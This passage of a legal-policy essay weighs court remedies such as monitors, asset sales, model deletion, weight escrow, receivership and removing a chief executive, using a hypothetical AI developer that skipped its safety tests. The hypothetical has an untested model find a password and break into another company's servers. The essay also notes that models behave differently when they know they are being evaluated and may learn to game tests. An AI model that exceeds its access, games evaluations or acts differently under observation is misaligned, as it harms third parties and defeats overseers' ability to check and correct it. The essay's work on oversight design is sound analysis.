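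The nonprofits will have more trouble with this defence than with any other. To grant their request, one trial judge would have to decide for the whole country whether the chance of a catastrophe outweighs the medical, scientific and economic value of models that don't exist yet. Most judges would leave that decision to legislators. California's narrower suit has a much better chance of producing an order, especially on its claim that OpenAI misled the public about how it ran its tests.

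## How each remedy would work on a frontier AI developer

California's suit against OpenAI may end in an order about how the company tests its models. If a developer disobeyed such an order, the judge would have no close precedent to follow. A hypothetical company makes the possible remedies easier to compare.

### The hypothetical: ExampleCo

ExampleCo is imaginary. It is based in California, trains some of the most capable models and has published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The framework promises that staff will not use a new model inside the company until they have tested how well it can hack and connected it to monitoring software. ExampleCo then does the following:

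- **January.** The company is behind schedule, so it lets a new model write code for its engineers before finishing the tests. The model finds a password and uses it to enter another company's servers. Engineers tell the chief executive, who decides not to report it.
- **April.** An employee tells the attorney general, who sues under the Unfair Competition Law. The judge issues a preliminary injunction: ExampleCo must report every incident within three days and finish its tests before using any new model.
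- **July.** ExampleCo calls its next model an "update", skips the tests and puts it to work. The attorney general finds out, and in August the judge holds the company in contempt.

California's contempt fines are too small to deter a company of ExampleCo's size, so the judge considers structural remedies. For each remedy, the judge needs to know what it would let the court see, what it could stop and how soon, how ExampleCo could evade it, and what it might damage.

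### A monitor with access to models and staff

A monitor who only read ExampleCo's policies would find nothing wrong, because the policies were good and the company ignored them. The order would have to give the monitor's team access to:

- **Training runs.** The team needs notice before a large run starts, and access to the saved versions of the model and the test results as the run proceeds.
- **Internal deployments.** ExampleCo must list every place where its staff use a model, what the model can reach, and whether monitoring software covers it. The team can read samples of what the models actually did.
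- **Incident logs.** The team gets a live copy, including near misses, that ExampleCo cannot edit.
- **Staff.** The team can read internal messages and talk privately to anyone, including people who have left.

Testing only the finished model would miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

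Two developers already give outsiders some of this access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements. The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The details of OpenAI's come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

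| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people have access; one assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they can examine | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased one, and their written reasoning |
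| Limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto, but can remove material in set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |

METR has shown that an outsider with this kind of access can disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. ExampleCo's monitor would need to be just as willing to disagree, because the developer normally decides whether it has reached the thresholds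 at which a framework's stricter duties often begin.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was at least free to disclose the removal. A court monitor should send the full report to the judge, who would decide what the public could read. Transluce's terms come closest to this, because OpenAI's foundation will receive the complete findings through its safety committee.

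OpenAI's rules on how assessors talk to its staff would not work at ExampleCo. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which would have exposed the whistleblower at ExampleCo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

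The company can end any of these arrangements unless a court orders them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A court order would not resolve Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry socially. The judge could require disclosure of personal relationships and exclude people with serious conflicts, but exclusions would shrink an already small pool of experts.

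Even a monitor with full access would have trouble testing some models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's work with OpenAI has shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A model might therefore pass the monitor's tests and still misbehave in ordinary use. Reading records of how the developer actually uses the model internally would help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test during that use, though it might still suspect that someone is watching.

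The monitor also needs a quick way to stop something dangerous. If the monitor reports that ExampleCo is using an untested model, the order could require the company to stop using it for three days while the judge hears both sides. Only the judge could extend the pause. This limit matters because appeals courts have objected when judges gave outsiders too much judicial authority, as with the Interior Department's monitor and Microsoft's special master.

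A monitor could realistically start in about three weeks if ExampleCo cooperates. Transluce published its terms on 13 November and expected to begin work in early December. But ExampleCo probably wouldn't cooperate. It could move sensitive conversations to private phones, train its models to pass the monitor's tests, or dispute every request for access. Arnao and colleagues suggest that Google's technical committee should presume there is a problem if a dispute lasts more than 30 days. A day or two would be a better limit at a company that releases new models every few months.

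A monitor would mainly harm security and candour. Each new person with access gives an attacker another target. Attackers stole a key to public models from METR in March this year, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Having the monitor's team work only on ExampleCo's own machines would reduce this risk. Employees would also become less willing to write down their worries once they knew an outsider would read them, and that is harder to prevent.

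### Selling part of the company

A forced sale could stop ExampleCo from using the assets it sold, but a developer's three main assets are hard to sell together. The court would learn nothing from the sale about what ExampleCo had hidden.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to transfer because they are a computer file. But ExampleCo would still have the model unless someone deleted all its copies, including those at cloud providers. Computing capacity is harder to sell, since developers rent much of it under long contracts and the providers might have to approve the buyer. Researchers can't be sold, and they could refuse to join the buyer. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so they could also leave for another developer.

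A buyer that got the weights without the developer's staff might be unable to operate the model safely. The FTC's study of merger remedies found that sales of selected assets failed more often than sales of whole businesses, and selling only the weights would be an extreme case of selling selected assets.

The sale could also leave two companies with a dangerous model instead of one, because ExampleCo's researchers know how they made it and could train another. Many of the buyers that could afford a frontier model are competitors, which raises antitrust problems, and a smaller buyer might have worse security. Selling computing capacity would be safer, because the buyer would get chips but not ExampleCo's methods. But ExampleCo could rent replacements unless the order also capped how much computing capacity it could use.

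Separation would make the most sense for ExampleCo's testing team. The people who skipped the tests worked for the executives who wanted the model released early. Moving the team into an independent company would remove that conflict, much as AT&T's breakup removed its reason to obstruct MCI. However, if ExampleCo were the testing company's only customer, the testers would still have a strong reason to please it. The court would have to control the testing company's funding and make it hard for ExampleCo to switch to another tester.

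A sale would probably take years, even without appeals. ExampleCo could weaken it by transferring poor documentation or licensing the same capabilities back. A sale would also be a poor remedy for a company that hid an incident, because it would not address the concealment.

### Deleting a model

Deletion avoids the danger of a sale because nobody receives the model. The FTC has obtained several deletion orders, mostly by settlement. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled people about how it used their photos, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent.

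The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is a closer comparison. The FTC alleged that the company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, and that the company had broken a 2010 order on data security. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the photos it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

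These settlements show that a company can agree to delete a model, but not that a court could force a frontier developer to delete its main product. Neither company gave up something its business still depended on. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, and Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said its latest model did not use the photos at issue.

The legal reason for deletion is also different. Everalbum and WW had no right to use the data, so deleting the models took away what they had gained by breaking the law. ExampleCo may have trained its model lawfully and broken the law only by using it before finishing the tests. Finishing them would fix that violation, so a judge who ordered deletion would have to explain why the model could never be made safe.

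ExampleCo could evade the deletion order by keeping a hidden copy of the model, or by training a replacement on the model's answers before deleting it. Searching ExampleCo's storage would not reveal that training, so the monitor would also need to check the replacement's training data. Deletion could also destroy evidence of how the model escaped, and because it is irreversible, an appeals court would almost certainly suspend the order.

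Locking up the weights would be much better. ExampleCo could encrypt them with two keys and give one to a court officer, so that nobody could run the model without the court's permission. The company could do this within days, and could get the model back if it passed its tests or won its appeal.

### Putting a receiver in charge

A receiver could see everything ExampleCo has and stop any model immediately. A federal judge put a receiver in control of Stanford Financial within days, but did so for California's prisons only after years of failed orders. Before appointing a receiver for ExampleCo, a judge would have to explain why a monitor and a pause were not enough.

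The receiver would need technical expertise as well as legal authority. A lawyer could secure the offices, but someone on the team would have to be able to tell whether a model is really about to do something dangerous or an engineer is inventing an excuse for delay. Running ExampleCo would take many more people than METR's assessment at Anthropic did, and most people who could do the work already have jobs at an AI developer.

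A receiver would soon have trouble funding the company, because training and operating frontier models costs billions of dollars a year and investors may stop paying if a court takes over. A judge can let the receiver borrow and promise lenders that they will be paid first. These loans would cover a few months of wages and cloud bills, but lenders are unlikely to finance a new generation of models on those terms.

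Events at OpenAI show how quickly an AI developer's staff might leave. On 17 November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats.

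The board had clear legal authority to fire Altman, but the employees could take most of OpenAI's value with them if they left. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. ExampleCo's employees would have similar reasons to resist a receiver who delayed a profitable model.

A court would have some advantages over OpenAI's board, which gave employees almost no explanation. A judge would publish findings that ExampleCo had hidden an attack and broken an order. Some staff would probably be relieved, since one of them reported the company. The receiver could also pay bonuses to people who stayed and keep trusted research leaders in place.

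The judge could not stop a competitor from hiring employees who left ExampleCo. An injunction binds ExampleCo, its officers and people who help it evade the order. It does not normally bind former employees who start again elsewhere, so a receivership could end with the same people building the same kind of model at a company that no court supervises.

A receiver with authority only over safety would be less likely to cause a revolt. The court order could give the receiver control of testing, security, incident reports and approval of new models for use, along with a fixed share of the company's computing power.

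### Removing the chief executive

Removing ExampleCo's chief executive would fit better than a sale, because the chief executive personally decided to hide the January incident. But removal would not let the court see anything it can't see now, and it could stop only decisions that depended on that person. It might be quick if the chief executive settled, as Musk did with the SEC in two days. Otherwise, it could take years, as it did at the NRA.

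The effect depends on who chooses the replacement. Suppose ExampleCo had the structure that Fortune described in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

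Removing one founder under this structure would leave the other six in control of most shareholder votes. A court could end that control only by making five of them leave the holding company, which would be very hard to justify if only one had hidden the incident. The trust gives the judge a better option, because its majority on the board could choose a chief executive willing to delay models. The order could also require that the trustees receive the monitor's reports. This option depends on the trustees being willing to act against the founders, and on nobody amending the trust's powers to weaken it. The order should therefore require the court's approval for any amendment made while the order is in force.

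OpenAI's structure would lead to a different order. Its foundation appoints all the company's directors, so a new chief executive would answer to people the foundation chose. But most of those directors can sit on both boards. If they had also known about the January incident, removing only the chief executive would let other participants in the cover-up pick the successor. An attorney general could ask a court to remove foundation directors for a serious breach of duty, and the foundation could then replace the company's board.

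In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the votes to remove Sam Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out. A judge could make such a removal binding, so a staff revolt would not be enough to bring the chief executive back. ExampleCo could still evade the order by keeping the former chief executive as an unofficial adviser, and it might lose researchers loyal to that person.

### Court delays and model releases

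METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists five evaluations of new OpenAI models between 27 February 2025 and 26 June 2026, an average of one every four months. This gives a rough idea of how often models change. The true interval is shorter, because one evaluation covered two models and METR does not evaluate every model. The last column of the table shows how many models OpenAI would produce during the delays in earlier cases at a rate of one every four months.

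| Case | What took the time | Delay | New models at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Financial | From complaint to receiver | Days | 0 |
| Rikers Island | From contempt finding to choice of manager | 14 months | 3 or 4 |
| Apple | From injunction taking effect to contempt finding | 15 months | About 4 |
| Google advertising | From complaint to ruling on remedies | 3 years 7 months | About 11 |
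| National Rifle Association | From complaint to ban on LaPierre | 3 years 11 months | About 12 |
| California prisons | From complaint to receiver | 5 years | About 15 |
| AT&T | From complaint to breakup | 9 years | About 27 |

Developers may also make more progress during each delay than they used to. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

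The wording of a California order can greatly affect these delays. An appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires someone to act, but not one that only forbids something. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that an order to replace a county supervisor required action, so the supervisor stayed in office during the appeal. An appeal might likewise suspend an order to replace ExampleCo's chief executive, but an order not to run an untested model should remain in force unless a court suspends it. A receiver's appointment also remains in force unless the company posts a bond in an amount set by the trial judge.

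### An order that gets stricter

ExampleCo's judge could save time by setting out in advance what will happen after each further violation. The order would first close the loophole that ExampleCo used in July, by treating any version as new if it has had more than a set amount of extra training or has gained access to more systems. It could then continue as follows:

| Step | Trigger | What happens | How it ends |
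|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The contempt finding in August | The monitor gets full access, and executives certify every month that they have reported all incidents | Two years without a violation |
| Pause | The monitor reports an untested model in use, a hidden incident, or a refusal of access lasting more than 24 hours | ExampleCo stops using the model concerned, and the judge holds a hearing within three days | An independent expert confirms that ExampleCo has done the tests or fixed the problem |
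| Safety receiver | The judge finds that ExampleCo evaded a pause or knowingly broke the order again | A receiver takes over safety decisions, and executives who knew about the violation lose any part in them | The receiver returns control in stages, with inspections for a year afterwards |
| Full receiver | The safety receiver cannot control a serious and immediate danger | The receiver replaces the board and managers for up to six months and locks up dangerous models | The judge approves new leaders and a plan for the company |

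Only the three-day pause would start automatically. The court would still need evidence and a hearing before appointing either receiver, because a judge cannot decide in August that a violation in December will justify taking over a company. The monitor's reports would help prove the case for a receiver by recording, with dates, what ExampleCo did after each milder measure.

The table omits a sale and deletion because neither fits these violations. A judge could consider a sale if the full receiver concluded that no new leadership could run ExampleCo safely. By then the receiver would control the weights, so ExampleCo would find it harder to keep a secret copy.

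### Objections to the order

The most basic problem is that there is no agreed way to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra warned against "putting the cart before the horse" by talking about audits when there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers do not make standard claims that an auditor could check, and a model with good scores may have learned to game the tests.

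This is a strong objection to any order that tells a monitor to decide whether a model is safe. It is weaker against ExampleCo's order, whose triggers are facts such as whether staff ran a test, reported an incident or let the monitor in. But ExampleCo could run every required test, report everything on time and still release a dangerous model. A judge could add better tests to the order, but only after researchers had developed them.

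A second objection is that strict penalties encourage people to hide more incidents. If every incident could make a receivership more likely, engineers might stop looking for them. The triggers therefore depend on whether ExampleCo hides an incident, and a prompt report brings no penalty by itself. A report could still lead to bad publicity or lawsuits, so the order should also protect staff who make one and let them speak directly to the monitor.

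ExampleCo would also argue that a pause would let competitors that may be less careful take the lead. This could happen, particularly if the pause lasted for months, and it is a good reason to pause one model at a time and let the company end the pause by doing its tests. But ExampleCo promised to do those tests before it had any dispute with the court, and competitors that keep similar promises already spend time and money on the same kind of testing. If a company could avoid an order by pointing to less careful competitors, any developer that had such competitors could do the same.

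Finally, the monitor may become too friendly with the company. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all had to negotiate their access with the developers they examine, and an evaluator that wants continued access has a reason to soften its criticism. Refusing payment from the companies for this work, as METR and Transluce do, helps, but a monitorship lasting years needs reliable funding. The judge could make ExampleCo pay into an account that only the court controls, and could change the monitor's team partway through. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund embedded evaluators and protect their independence.
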